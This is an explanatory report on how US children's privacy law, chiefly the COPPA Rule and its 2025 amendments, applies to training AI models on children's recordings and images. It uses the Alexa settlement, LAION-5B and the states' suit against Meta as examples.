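Schools could also ask parents directly, as the MyST researchers did. A classroom tool also makes it easier than a smart speaker does to leave one child out of a training set. Each pupil normally logs in, so the vendor knows whose voice it has recorded and doesn't have to identify the child by voice.

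### Photographs and videos taken from the web

Parents can at least contact the company behind a toy or reading tool, but they have no such contact when material is scraped, or copied automatically from websites. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions that the German nonprofit LAION published in 2022. Developers used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

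In June 2024, Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children through the list, and a month later it reported 190 of Australian children. Some captions or links gave the child's name. One picture showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister, with enough information to identify both girls and the hospital. Human Rights Watch had looked at less than 0.0001% of the list, or fewer than 6,000 images, and considered its count a serious underestimate.

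LAION confirmed that its list included the Brazilian photographs and promised to remove them. It disputed that models trained on the list could reproduce personal data exactly. It also argued that taking pictures off the internet was the best protection, and that children and their guardians were responsible for doing so. Taking a photograph offline does little for a family if a developer has already downloaded a copy.

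By then LAION had already withdrawn the list, because Stanford researchers had found in December 2023 that it included links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. This method depends on such lists, and nobody keeps one for ordinary birthday photographs, so links to those remain until someone finds them and complains. Removing a link also doesn't delete copies of the picture that people have already downloaded.

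Videos supply both faces and voices. AudioSet, which Google released in 2017 for training software to recognise sounds, covers about two million ten-second YouTube clips and has a category called "Child speech, kid speaking". Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips that DeepMind published the same year, has one for "crawling baby". Both datasets, which researchers still use, include children by design, and the labels make them easy to find.

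Much less is public about the video that companies use to train their newest commercial models. Google confirmed to CNBC in June 2025 that it trains AI models on a subset of YouTube's videos, but did not say which ones. Excluding videos that uploaders mark as made for children would not keep children out of such a subset, because the mark describes the intended audience, and a parent's video of a school play is usually meant for adults.

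## What does US federal law require before training?

COPPA allows a company to train AI models on children's recordings if a parent agrees in advance and the company eventually deletes the recordings. The COPPA Rule is stricter if another company does the training. The rule is hard to apply to what software computes from a recording, including the trained model.

Suppose a small company sells a plush dinosaur that answers questions from children aged four to seven. The dinosaur sends each question to the company's server as audio. After the server answers, the company could delete the audio, keep it to train its own speech recogniser, let its chatbot supplier train on it, or keep only its acoustic features.

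### Who has to comply

The dinosaur company is an operator, COPPA's term for a business that runs an online service and collects personal information from its users. Under the rule in the eCFR, the FTC decides whether a service is directed to children from factors such as its subject matter, characters, marketing and audience. A talking dinosaur is clearly directed to children, so the company must treat everyone who speaks to the dinosaur as a child, including adults.

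The maker of a general dictation app has duties under COPPA only if it has actual knowledge that it is "collecting or maintaining" a child's personal information. Because "maintaining" is included, those duties can apply even if the maker learns only after the recording that the speaker is a child. Services that target children, but not as their main audience, may ask every visitor's age first and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13.

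COPPA covers information that a company collects online from a child. The FTC accepted this limit when it discussed inferred data, saying that it cannot treat data derived from other sources as a child's personal information. COPPA therefore appears not to cover a photograph of a two-year-old that a father posts and a dataset builder copies. The same would be true of many of the pictures in LAION's list. COPPA also exempts many nonprofit organisations.

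A model developer that buys recordings from the dinosaur company may also avoid liability. In 2024, the FTC proposed to cover companies that knowingly receive children's data from another child-directed service without collecting it directly. It dropped the proposal, partly because such a company has no contact with the parents whose consent it would need. The seller remains liable if it releases recordings without permission. The FTC also said that a company that receives data flagged as a child's has actual knowledge and is directly liable. It was discussing advertising, but the same reasoning could apply to a developer that buys recordings labelled "age 5".

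### What the company must tell the parent

Unless an exception applies, a company must send the parent a direct notice before its product records a child. The notice must say what information the company intends to collect, how it will use that information, and who else will receive it and why. A longer notice on the company's website must name each outside recipient and include the data retention policy.

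The parent must then give verifiable consent. The eCFR lists several methods, such as a signed form, a card payment, a phone call to trained staff, or a photo of the parent's face that both software and a person check against an identity document. Companies that do not disclose children's information to others may also use an email or text message with a follow-up confirmation, which makes consent easier to obtain for in-house training. The difference could be large, since an industry programme told the FTC that at most 11% of parents offered the card method use it, even when they know they will get the money back. The 2025 amendments let companies check a card without charging it.

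Parental consent covers only the practices described in the notice. A company that makes a material change to those practices must ask again, and training on recordings that parents had allowed only for answering questions would almost certainly be a material change. This is awkward for a company that built a large archive before it considered training, because it would have to find the parents again.

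Section 312.6 of the rule gives parents continuing rights to review what a company holds about their child, refuse further use or collection, and have the information deleted. The rule treats information as deleted when the company no longer holds it in retrievable form and cannot get it back in the normal course of business. This definition works well for audio files but poorly for models. Nobody normally retrieves recordings from a model's weights, so a company could argue that it has fully complied while keeping everything the model learned.

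Section 312.7 bars a company from requiring a child to disclose more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity, even if a parent consents. For example, the dinosaur could not demand a home address before telling a story. The section is less useful against training because the dinosaur needs the audio to answer, and the section does not expressly limit what the company does with that audio afterwards. Common Sense Media asked the FTC for guidance that companies should de-identify and aggregate most children's data before using it for machine learning, but the agency left the section unchanged.

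### Answering and deleting

In 2013, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) classified audio files of a child's voice as personal information, as Manatt's *FTC Speaks Out on Childrens Voice Recordings* recounts. Companies offering voice search then needed a parent's consent to receive a child's spoken question, even if they turned it into text and deleted the audio at once. Several companies asked the FTC to exempt audio that they deleted "almost instantaneously".

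The Federal Trade Commission responded in October 2017 with its *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule*, which described when it would not take action against a company for collecting such audio without consent. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the policy did not apply if the company asked the child for other personal information by voice, such as a name or address, or made any other use of the file before destroying it. *FTC’s New COPPA Guidance on Recording Children’s Voices*, from the law firm Fenwick, warned that the agency might treat machine learning as a further use that needs consent.

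The 2017 policy was only a promise about enforcement. The 2025 amendments put the exception into the rule itself, as section 312.5(c)(9). The dinosaur company can now answer a child without a parent's consent if it meets all of these conditions:

- It collects an audio file containing the child's voice and no other personal information.
- It uses the file only to respond to the child's specific request.
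- It does not disclose the file.
- It deletes the file immediately after responding.

It doesn't have to send the parent a direct notice, but its website must describe how it uses the audio and state that it deletes the files immediately.

A company that keeps the audio for training breaks the last condition. A company that trains on the audio and immediately deletes it still breaks the condition about use, because training helps the company answer future requests from other children rather than the one this child made. The 2025 text doesn't mention machine learning, but it leaves little room on this point for the doubt Fenwick described.

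The exception is harder to combine with training because consent has to come before collection, but a developer learns which recordings are useful only after the software has got them wrong. The dinosaur company therefore needs advance consent from every family whose recordings it might want to keep. It can't operate without consent and then save the recordings the software got wrong.

The condition about other personal information also excludes many products. A toy maker that deletes the audio but stores a transcript under the child's name has collected more than an audio file. Bondu's administration panel held transcripts with names and birth dates, so a product run that way would need a parent's consent however quickly it deleted the audio.

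Read literally, the condition might exclude every online toy, because a toy normally sends an IP address along with the audio, and the rule counts an IP address as personal information. A separate exception lets companies collect such identifiers to run their service, but it also applies only if they collect no other personal information. The FTC is very unlikely to have intended each exception to prevent companies from using the other, but the rule has no wording that combines them.

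No equivalent exception exists for faces. kidSAFE, an industry programme that the FTC has approved to certify companies' compliance, suggested letting a company use a child's photograph briefly to make a cartoon and then delete it. The FTC declined, saying it did not have enough evidence to widen the exception.

### Keeping the audio for the company's own recogniser

If the dinosaur company wants to train its own speech recogniser, it needs verifiable parental consent to collect and use the recordings, and its direct notice to parents must describe that use. One consent can cover both answering the child's questions and training the software.

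The rule requires the notice to explain clearly and completely how the company intends to use the information, but how precisely it must describe training is open to argument. Advocates asked the FTC to make companies match each type of data to its purpose, but the FTC refused because the notices could become too complex. A company might therefore write that it uses voice recordings "to improve our services" and argue that this includes training, though many parents would not understand it that way. The argument would be weaker still if the company planned to sell the recogniser to other firms, since that goes well beyond improving the dinosaur.

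The rule also leaves unclear whether a parent can accept the toy and refuse the training. A parent may refuse further use of a child's information at any time, but the company may then end the service, subject to section 312.7, which bars companies from making a child disclose more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. The parent could argue that the dinosaur can answer questions without storing recordings, so the company is demanding more than the activity requires. This argument fits the purpose of section 312.7, but the section's wording concerns what the child discloses, and the child discloses the same audio whether or not the company uses it for training.

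Section 312.10 limits how long the company can keep the recordings. The FTC proposed to forbid retention for any "secondary purpose", and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether improving a product would count as one. The agency dropped the phrase after answering that a company may collect information for several purposes, including product improvement, if it publicly lists each purpose with the business need and a time for deletion.

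That answer leaves considerable room for training. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had asked the FTC to allow retention only for as long as necessary and proportionate to provide the service a child or parent requested. This wording would have ruled out most archives of training data, because a toy doesn't need old recordings to answer a new question. The FTC rejected it, saying that sections 312.7 and 312.10 already gave enough protection.

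The company may still keep recordings only for as long as its stated purpose reasonably requires, and never indefinitely. The FTC had enforced an earlier version of this section against Amazon. In the 2025 amendments, it refused requests to allow permanent storage for lifetime subscriptions and game histories, but said that a company could set a period starting when the child last uses the service. If the dinosaur company sets a period of three years and a child plays with the toy for four, the company can keep her first recording for seven years.

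The rule sets no maximum retention period, and it is hard to say when recordings are no longer needed for training, because a developer can always claim that old ones will help the next model. The MyST results, in which the first ten hours of children's speech brought most of the improvement, would be good evidence against a very long period, except perhaps where the company is looking for rare accents or speech disorders. The written policy at least commits the company to a reason and a deadline, which the FTC can compare with what the company does. The FTC estimated that writing a policy takes about ten hours.

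The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and the deadline for publishing these policies passed in April 2026. Toy makers covered by COPPA must therefore now have a schedule like Miko's.

### Letting another company train on the audio

The dinosaur company can send audio to its chatbot supplier to get an answer, provided its notices disclose this. The FTC treats a disclosure as integral to a service, and requires no separate consent for it, if it is necessary to provide what the customer asked for. The FTC does not treat disclosing children's information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" as integral, so a company must get a parent's consent for that separately from consent to its own collection and use.

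The statement about AI appears in the FTC's published explanation of the amendments. The rule itself uses only the general word "integral", so a court could in principle interpret it differently. It is hard to see how, because a supplier can answer a child's question without training on it, as BabyMilu's terms with OpenAI are supposed to ensure.

The definition of a third party leads to the same result. Under the eCFR text, a supplier that supports the toy's internal operations is not a third party as long as it uses the information for nothing else. It becomes one if it trains its own general model on the audio. A contractor that trains a recogniser solely for the toy is a harder case. The toy company could say that the contractor is only helping to maintain the toy's service. A parent could answer that the rule limits such support to what is necessary, and that the toy worked before the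 training.

The FTC requires separate consent before a company discloses information to a third party, meaning any entity other than the one providing the service or those supporting its operations. A toy maker's sister company that trains models for their corporate group would normally be a third party. The requirement also applies to "data clean rooms", shared systems in which companies match their data.

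Parents can give the second consent during sign-up or later, when it becomes relevant. Some companies suggested an unticked box on the sign-up page. The FTC left the design open but ruled out screens that mislead or pressure parents. The company must identify the recipients and their purposes, and it cannot withhold the toy from a child whose parent refuses. It must also obtain written assurance that the recipient will keep the recordings secure. If the recipient uses the recordings for a purpose the notice did not mention, that violates the rule.

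Removing the child's name from an audio file does not avoid these requirements, because the rule treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information by itself. But a company could probably give a developer a transcript without asking anyone if the transcript contains nothing that identifies the child and the company doesn't link it to an account.

These rules favour companies large enough to train their own models. Amazon can include training in the general permission for its children's service, while a small toy maker that depends on another company's model has to ask parents twice and accept that many will refuse. Extra consent makes sense when recordings leave the company, since each new holder can lose or misuse them. But that risk doesn't explain why parents should have no separate choice about training itself, which affects a model's weights in the same way whichever company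 does it.

### Keeping only the acoustic features

The dinosaur company might try to avoid these duties by deleting the audio and keeping the grid of numbers that its recogniser computed. Whether that works depends mainly on the 2025 provision on biometric identifiers, which covers any identifier that "can be used for the automated or semi-automated recognition of an ..." and gives voiceprints and facial templates as examples.

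Industry groups wanted the FTC to write "is used" instead of "can be used." A company that stored voiceprints without ever comparing them would then have had no duties. The FTC answered that COPPA protects information that can identify or contact a child, whatever a company does with it. A phone number is personal information even if nobody calls it. The agency also feared that the narrower wording would encourage companies to stockpile sensitive data and make the rule harder to enforce.

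The FTC dropped its proposal to cover all "data derived from voice data", which would have included all acoustic features. Critics said that much of this data does not identify anyone and that COPPA gave the agency no authority over it. They also said the proposal could cause problems for connected toys and for speech software that people with disabilities use, and that it conflicted with the planned exception for audio files. The FTC said it had had templates in mind, such as those for facial recognition, and that the proposed wording might include data that "cannot currently be used to identify and contact a specific individual".

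Detailed voice features are better read as biometric identifiers if they preserve enough of the voice to recognise the child. Speaker recognition software typically computes voiceprints from numbers very similar to the detailed features that speech recognisers use, so the dinosaur company could produce a voiceprint of every child in its archive whenever it liked. This is the kind of stockpiling that led the FTC to reject the wording "is used". The company could argue that it may keep features because the FTC considered covering them and decided against it. That argument is right for average loudness or speaking rate, but much less convincing for detailed features.

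Features that engineers have altered to hide the speaker fall between these extremes. Whether they count as personal information would depend on how well the best available software can still recognise the voice, and the FTC's word "currently" suggests that their status could change. A company that deletes its audio in 2026 but keeps features that seem anonymous might find a few years later that those features have become personal information.

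The rule also covers information about a child that a company collects from the child and combines with an identifier. Features computed from a child's speech and stored under the child's account number would probably qualify, even if they were too coarse to serve as a voiceprint. The company could argue that it computed the features rather than collected them. However, the FTC excluded data inferred from sources other than a child, and these features come from the child's own speech.

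The trained weights fit the rule's definitions less closely. Personal information must be individually identifiable, and no weight in an ordinary speech recogniser belongs to one child. On that view, the company must delete the recordings by the date in its policy but may keep the recogniser indefinitely. The argument fails for a small model that recognises one particular child, such as the "acoustic model" behind an Alexa voice ID, because that model is a voiceprint. It is also doubtful for a model from which someone could extract memorised recordings. The rule does not mention models or weights, so these answers depend on definitions that the FTC wrote for other things.

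### The missing rules for schools

If a school bought the dinosaur for its reading corner, the company might ask the school, rather than the parents, for permission. The FTC's guidance has allowed this for educational uses, but the rule contains no such exception. In 2024, the FTC proposed adding one and defining a "school-authorized education purpose". It postponed the change because the Department of Education was planning to amend its regulations on pupils' records, and the two sets of changes might have conflicted.

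The FTC said it would continue to apply its existing guidance, so companies such as SoapBox Labs have no firm rule on whether a school can permit a vendor to train on pupils' voices.

### Bills to cover teenagers

COPPA's protection ends when a child turns 13, and both chambers of Congress have passed bills to extend it. The Senate passed its version, COPPA 2.0, on 5 March 2026 without a roll-call vote. It would cover teenagers aged 13 to 16 unless they consent themselves, according to The Washington Times (2026).

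The House passed its own version of COPPA 2.0 on 29 June, by 267 votes to 117, as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) explains that this version defines a child as someone under 14 and a teenager as someone aged 14 to 17, and bans advertising that uses either group's personal information to target them. A company that wanted to train on a 13-year-old's voice would need a parent's consent under the House bill, whereas the Senate bill would let it ask the 13-year-old instead.

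Both bills would also make it harder for general-audience services to claim not to know a user's age. The Senate's standard includes knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). The House bill covers companies that should have known. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) says a court would probably ask what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. A company with thousands of recordings of high-pitched voices asking for cartoons might then be expected to know that it was recording children.

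The House and Senate are fairly close on privacy. Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026 Redline Comparison of the Children and Teens’ Online Privacy Protection* (2026) found that the House draft had moved towards the Senate's on consent and knowledge. The chambers disagree more over another part of the package, the Kids Online Safety Act. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the House removed the act's duty of care, which would require platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind. Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) reported that a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of the act on 5 August.

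Lawmakers had still not agreed on the competing bills by 9 October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). In mid-November, senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence policy bill, Mollenkamp reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). Until Congress passes a final version, a company can train on a 13-year-old's recordings without any duty under COPPA.

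## What happened in the Alexa case?

On 31 May 2023, the US Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf over the recordings and location data that Alexa collects. The two sides had already agreed to a settlement, which a federal judge in Seattle approved in July. Amazon paid $25 million and agreed to delete some children's data, but it could keep every model it had trained.

### What the government alleged

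Amazon began selling Alexa products for children in May 2018, including the Echo Dot Kids Edition, a speaker. By default, Amazon kept children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if a child had not used Alexa for years. According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon still held the data of thousands of children who had stopped using their accounts. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it, Amazon began offering automatic deletion but kept indefinite retention as the default.

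Until mid-2019, when parents deleted a recording, Amazon kept the transcript in other databases and could use it to improve its products. Parents had good reason to think the transcript was gone too, because the play button and the text both disappeared from the screen.

The complaint also alleged that 30,000 employees could access the recordings of all Alexa users, including adults, between August 2018 and September 2019. About 15,000 of them had no business need for that access, and many did not work on Alexa products. The complaint does not state how many employees listened to any recordings.

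Amazon used children's audio and transcripts to refine Alexa's speech recognition and language processing.

### Amazon's reasons for keeping the recordings

Under the COPPA Rule, how long a company may keep children's data depends on the purpose for which it collected the data. Amazon gave three purposes, and the complaint responds to each in paragraphs 24 and 25.

Amazon said it needed the recordings to respond to children's commands. The government answered that this takes a few seconds.

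Amazon also wanted parents to be able to review what their children had said. The government accepted that parents might want this, but said Amazon did not need to store the recordings forever to allow it.

Amazon's last reason for keeping the recordings was that they improved Alexa's speech recognition. The government answered that Amazon could continue improving it without keeping children's recordings indefinitely. Of the government's answers, this one matters most for AI training, but the complaint contains no argument or evidence for it. The complaint also doesn't specify how long would have been reasonable, so it offers little guidance to a company that keeps recordings for, say, two years.

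Amazon could have deleted old recordings on a schedule and still had a huge training set, because it constantly received new ones. If each of the 800,000 children made just one request a day, Amazon would collect about 290 million recordings a year. Deletion might have removed some rare kinds of speech, and Amazon could have replied that developers often want old recordings as well as new ones when they train a new model from scratch.

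### The four counts

Only one of the complaint's four counts was under COPPA. The others were under the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices towards customers of any age.

Two counts alleged deception. Amazon had told users of its Alexa phone app that they could delete their location data, and had told Alexa users and parents that they could delete voice recordings. The government said that in many cases Amazon kept some of the data. A deception claim depends on what the company told people, so Amazon could have avoided the count about voice recordings by disclosing that it kept transcripts.

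The unfairness count did not depend on a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The government argued that users could not avoid the injury because they had no way to check whether Amazon had deleted their data.

In the COPPA count, the government alleged that Amazon had broken the COPPA Rule by keeping children's recordings too long, giving parents incomplete notice about deletion, and keeping transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings. Disclosing that it kept the transcripts would not have been a defence to the last allegation, because the rule gives parents a right to deletion. The government asked for civil penalties only for breaches of the COPPA Rule.

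The government objected to Amazon training on data it should already have deleted. None of the counts treated training on children's recordings as unlawful in itself, and the government did not accuse Amazon of recording children without their parents' consent.

### What the order requires

Judge Tana Lin of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* on 19 July 2023. The table compares the order's terms with the allegations in the complaint.

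| Allegation | Legal basis | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely | COPPA; unfairness | Delete the data of child profiles that have been inactive for 18 months |
| Amazon kept transcripts after users or parents deleted recordings | COPPA (children); deception and unfairness (all users) | Delete audio and transcripts on request, and do not use them afterwards to build or improve products |
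| Amazon gave parents incomplete notice about deletion | COPPA | Publish why it keeps voice data and how to have the data deleted |
| Amazon kept location data after deletion requests | Deception; unfairness | Delete on request, and run a privacy programme for 20 years |
| Too many employees could access recordings | No separate count | Do not mislead users about access |

The $25 million penalty was about $31 per child profile, less than half the price of the children's speaker. Amazon takes in that amount about every 35 minutes, based on the annual revenue of more than $380 billion stated in the complaint.

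Amazon had six months to set up a process for finding inactive child profiles. Once it finds one, it has 90 days to delete the child's data, unless the child starts using the profile again or a parent asks Amazon to keep the data. In the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle, said some parents might be delighted to keep recordings for sentimental reasons.

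The order sets no limit on how long Amazon can keep recordings from a profile that remains in use. If a child talks to Alexa every week from age 5 to 12, Amazon could have seven years of recordings unless a parent has chosen otherwise. The order therefore left in place, for active users, the default that the government had called unlawful, although Amazon still had to obey the COPPA Rule's limit on retention.

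The remedy for employee access is also weak, because the order requires Amazon to restrict which employees can access location data but not which can access voice recordings.

An Amazon vice president must certify to the FTC every year for ten years that the company is complying. Amazon must also keep records of deletion requests and what it did about them.

### The "Data Product" clause

The order's main provision on AI concerns a "Data Product", which it defines as "any model, derived data, or other tool developed using" the location data, voice data or children's personal information the order covers. The definition includes inferences drawn from the data, any service the data have improved, and Alexa itself.

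After Amazon processes a deletion, it may not use the deleted information to create or improve any Data Product. This restriction does not limit Amazon's use of Data Products it created before the deletion.

Suppose a child asks Alexa for a joke in March, Amazon trains a speech recogniser on the recording in April, and her parent deletes the recording in May. Amazon must delete the audio and the transcript, and it can't use either to train another model in June. But it can keep using the April model indefinitely. It can probably also use that model's weights as the starting point for the June model, because the ban covers the child's information and the weights are part of an earlier Data Product. Her recording could then influence several generations of Alexa's models.

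A ban on training with deleted data matters when a company misses a copy, as Amazon allegedly did with the transcripts. If Amazon missed a copy again and trained on it, the training would breach the order separately from the failure to delete.

The broad definition of "Data Product" also helps Amazon. It includes "derived data", so Amazon could argue that it may keep acoustic features it computed in April from the child's recording, even after the parent deletes the recording in May. The parent could answer that detailed features are still the child's personal information, which Amazon must delete. That is harder to argue under this order than under the current COPPA Rule, because the order's list of personal information predates the 2025 amendments and does not mention voiceprints or other biometric identifiers.

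Amazon could perhaps keep some transcripts of children's speech after a parent asks for their deletion, because the order's definition of voice information excludes records that Amazon cannot reasonably link to other personal information. A child's audio is personal information by itself, but a transcript without a name or account number might not be.

The clause also contains a drafting mistake. It refers to deletions under "Sections I, IV(A) and IV(B)", but section IV is about notices, and the duties to delete data on request are in sections III(A) and III(B). The proposed order filed on 31 May 2023 has the same mistake. Another section, when citing its own paragraphs, also gives a section number that is one too high, so the parties probably removed a section late in drafting and did not correct the references. A court would almost certainly apply the clause to deletion requests, because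 the clause would otherwise have very little effect.

### How the two sides described the settlement

The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said COPPA never lets companies keep children's data permanently, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". In the same announcement, the FTC said the order would prohibit Amazon from using "such data" for training.

The order allows Amazon to train on a child's recording until a parent deletes it or the profile has been inactive long enough for Amazon to delete it. It doesn't require separate consent for training or make Amazon retrain anything. Many readers would take the director's statement to mean that Amazon could no longer train on children's voices. The statement is accurate if it emphasizes permanent storage, which also fits the FTC's position in 2025 that a company may keep children's data to improve a product if it sets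 a deadline. The FTC explained more clearly in its guidance for businesses that the ban applies after customers have told Amazon to delete the data.

The FTC has obtained orders in other cases that required companies to delete models. Here it accepted a sentence that expressly protects them.

In a statement, Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had designed its children's service to comply with COPPA and had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the service on Alexa, though this does not mean the agency approved it. Amazon said it kept recordings until parents deleted them so that parents could see how their children used Alexa and so that it could "provide and improve" its services. It also pointed out that parents could choose not to save recordings. The statement did not specifically address the allegations about transcripts or the 30,000 employees.

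A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Amazon had agreed to "a small modification" of its practices, namely removing inactive child profiles. This is a fair description of the order's effect on AI training.

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the judge did not rule on whether keeping children's recordings indefinitely to improve a speech recogniser broke the COPPA Rule. The complaint shows how the FTC interpreted the rule in 2023, but a court could interpret it differently.

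### Alexa since the settlement

Amazon has since moved Alexa to generative AI. The new version, Alexa+, is free for all Amazon Prime members, as Hively reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). The order covers Alexa+ because its definition of Alexa includes any comparable successor. A reviewer who tried Alexa+ on a children's speaker for ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids* noted that users do not have to repeat the wake word during a conversation. That makes it easier for a child to talk to Alexa, but it probably also means that Amazon receives more of what the child and anyone nearby says.

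In March 2025, Amazon ended the option to process recordings only on the device, giving generative AI as its reason. The option worked on three Echo models, only in the US and in English, and less than 0.03% of customers used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. Amazon switched those customers to "Don't save recordings", which still sends audio to its servers but doesn't keep it there.

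According to Amazon, choosing that setting also deletes the account's voice IDs. Alexa can then no longer recognise a child by voice on a shared speaker, so a parent who wants the children's service has to turn it on for the whole device.

Amazon still keeps transcripts for a time under this setting, but it now tells users so. It also states in its FAQs that it automatically deletes the audio of requests made through its shopping app but keeps the transcripts until the user deletes them. These disclosures would help Amazon against a new deception claim, but not against a claim that it kept a child's transcript after a parent asked for it to be deleted.

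In its reply to the lawsuit, Amazon pointed out that customers could delete recordings by speaking to Alexa. That no longer works with Alexa+, and it doesn't work on devices set up for children, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*. Parents can use the Alexa app instead. The restriction on children's devices may be sensible because it stops a child from erasing recordings that a parent wants to check.

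Users can also let Amazon store recordings but refuse their use in development. TechRadar's *Every Alexa privacy setting and how to change them* describes a switch for this under the heading "Help Improve Alexa". The order did not require this separate choice about training. A parent who wants to refuse has to find the switch and turn it off.

Amazon updated its children's privacy disclosure on 22 April 2026, the deadline for complying with most of the COPPA Rule's amendments. The disclosure allows Amazon to use children's information to improve its "products and services", not only Alexa. It says Amazon keeps the information for as long as its purposes require. The amended rule requires a deadline for deletion, and that wording doesn't contain one, although Amazon may publish one elsewhere.

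### Private lawsuits over Alexa recordings

Alexa users sued Amazon two years before the government did, in Garner v. Amazon. They argued that Amazon had deceived them by recording conversations without a wake word, storing the recordings indefinitely and profiting from them without paying, according to *Consumer Protection and Data Privacy Litigation*, a page by Labaton, one of their law firms. In July 2025, the judge let people who had registered an Alexa device sue as a group under Washington state's consumer protection law. He did not let people who lived with a device but hadn't registered one do the same, because they had no method for counting how often Alexa had wrongly recorded each of them, as MLex reported in *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025).

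The registered users' claim failed in March 2026. In *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Lasnik of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington found that Amazon had "clearly and repeatedly disclosed" that it kept recordings and used them to improve its services. He noted that nothing limited those services to Alexa. He was willing to assume that Amazon's promise to delete recordings was misleading because it kept the transcripts, but no plaintiff said they had tried to delete anything. The plaintiffs also argued that they had lost valuable voice data without payment. The judge assumed this could count as an injury, but they had no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading.

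Under the ruling, Amazon could defeat the state-law complaint about indefinite storage by showing that it had disclosed the practice. The COPPA Rule matters here because it limits how long a company may keep a child's recording, even if the company discloses that it plans to keep the recording indefinitely.

Three people who had not registered a device can pursue wiretapping claims over false wakes, in which Alexa records after mishearing its wake word. An Alexa device checks for the word about 2.4 million times a month and is wrong two or three times. About one recording in a hundred is a false wake. The judge held that using a device someone else bought does not bind a person to the buyer's contract with Amazon. Children don't register speakers either, so a visiting child might be able to make the same argument. But the ruling did not address children, and a court might treat parents' agreement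 as covering a child who lives with them.

In a second case, a federal judge in Illinois allowed a group lawsuit in November 2025 on behalf of state residents for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025). Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) put the group at 1.2 million people. The group's definition has no age limit, so it appears to include children whose parents enrolled them.

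The Illinois law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation, so one violation per person would come to $1.2 billion, almost 50 times the penalty in the government's case. Amazon denies the claims. It failed to get permission to appeal in March 2026, and the two sides scheduled a second attempt at mediation for 29 October, according to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025), which was updated three weeks before that date.

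## What if a company learns later that a user is a child?

Amazon knew which Alexa recordings came from children because parents had set up child profiles. Meta bans children under 13 from Facebook and Instagram, but some join by giving a false birth date, as OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) notes. Suppose a ten-year-old signs up for Instagram as a 14-year-old and posts videos of herself singing. Meta collects her face and voice data as it would any teenager's, and may train AI models on it. Months later, a moderator reviews her account and concludes that she is about ten.

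Meta could say that it had no actual knowledge that she was a child when she posted the videos, and COPPA covers a general-audience service only if it has that knowledge. Whether COPPA limits what Meta does with such videos afterwards became an issue in a lawsuit that a group of US states filed in 2023. A federal judge answered part of the question in June 2026, and the two sides settled in August, eight days after the trial began.

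### The states' case against Meta

The lawsuit was mostly about whether Meta had designed its platforms to be addictive and misled the public about the harm, but the states also accused Meta of breaking COPPA. They alleged that employees knew of specific users under 13 and "frequently elected to continue retaining and collecting data" without parents' consent, according to MediaPost's *Meta 'Frequently' Collected Data From Known Children, States Allege*. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the states also objected that Meta relied on the ages users gave instead of stricter checks such as facial recognition.

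The evidence appears in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed on 29 June. Meta collects images of users' faces, the sound of their voices, their contact details, and records of what they watch and like. One internal document put the number of US children under 13 visiting Facebook's website at about five million a month. The figure is old, because the document compares Facebook with Google+, which closed in 2019.

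Meta has several ways of finding these children. Some users later change their birth date to one that makes them under 13. Other users report accounts, and moderators review profiles and photographs. At times, moderators had to suspend an account if one child appeared in a quarter to a half of its photos and no single teenager or adult appeared in more than two. Once Meta has found a child, it can also look for the child's other accounts.

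When Meta suspects that a user is under 13, it disables the account, which it calls checkpointing. The user then has 30 days to prove with identification that they are at least 13. If they don't, Meta schedules the account for deletion but keeps the data for another 45 days, which it describes as standard industry practice and necessary for legal compliance. Permanent deletion takes another 90 days.

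The ten-year-old's videos could therefore remain on Meta's servers for 165 days after the moderator's decision. Meta acknowledged that the 45-day period had at times lasted six months or a year. If it lasted a year, the whole process would take about 16 months. If Meta trained a new model on day 50, the training data could include her videos even though Meta had already decided she was probably too young to have an account.

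The states claimed that Meta kept training machine-learning and generative AI models on the personal information of children it had identified as likely under 13, without parental consent. These machine-learning models include the software that chooses which posts and advertisements a user sees. The claim concerned training after Meta had identified the child, so it probably did not cover a model that Meta had trained on the girl's videos a month before the moderator's review.

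### What the judge decided about training

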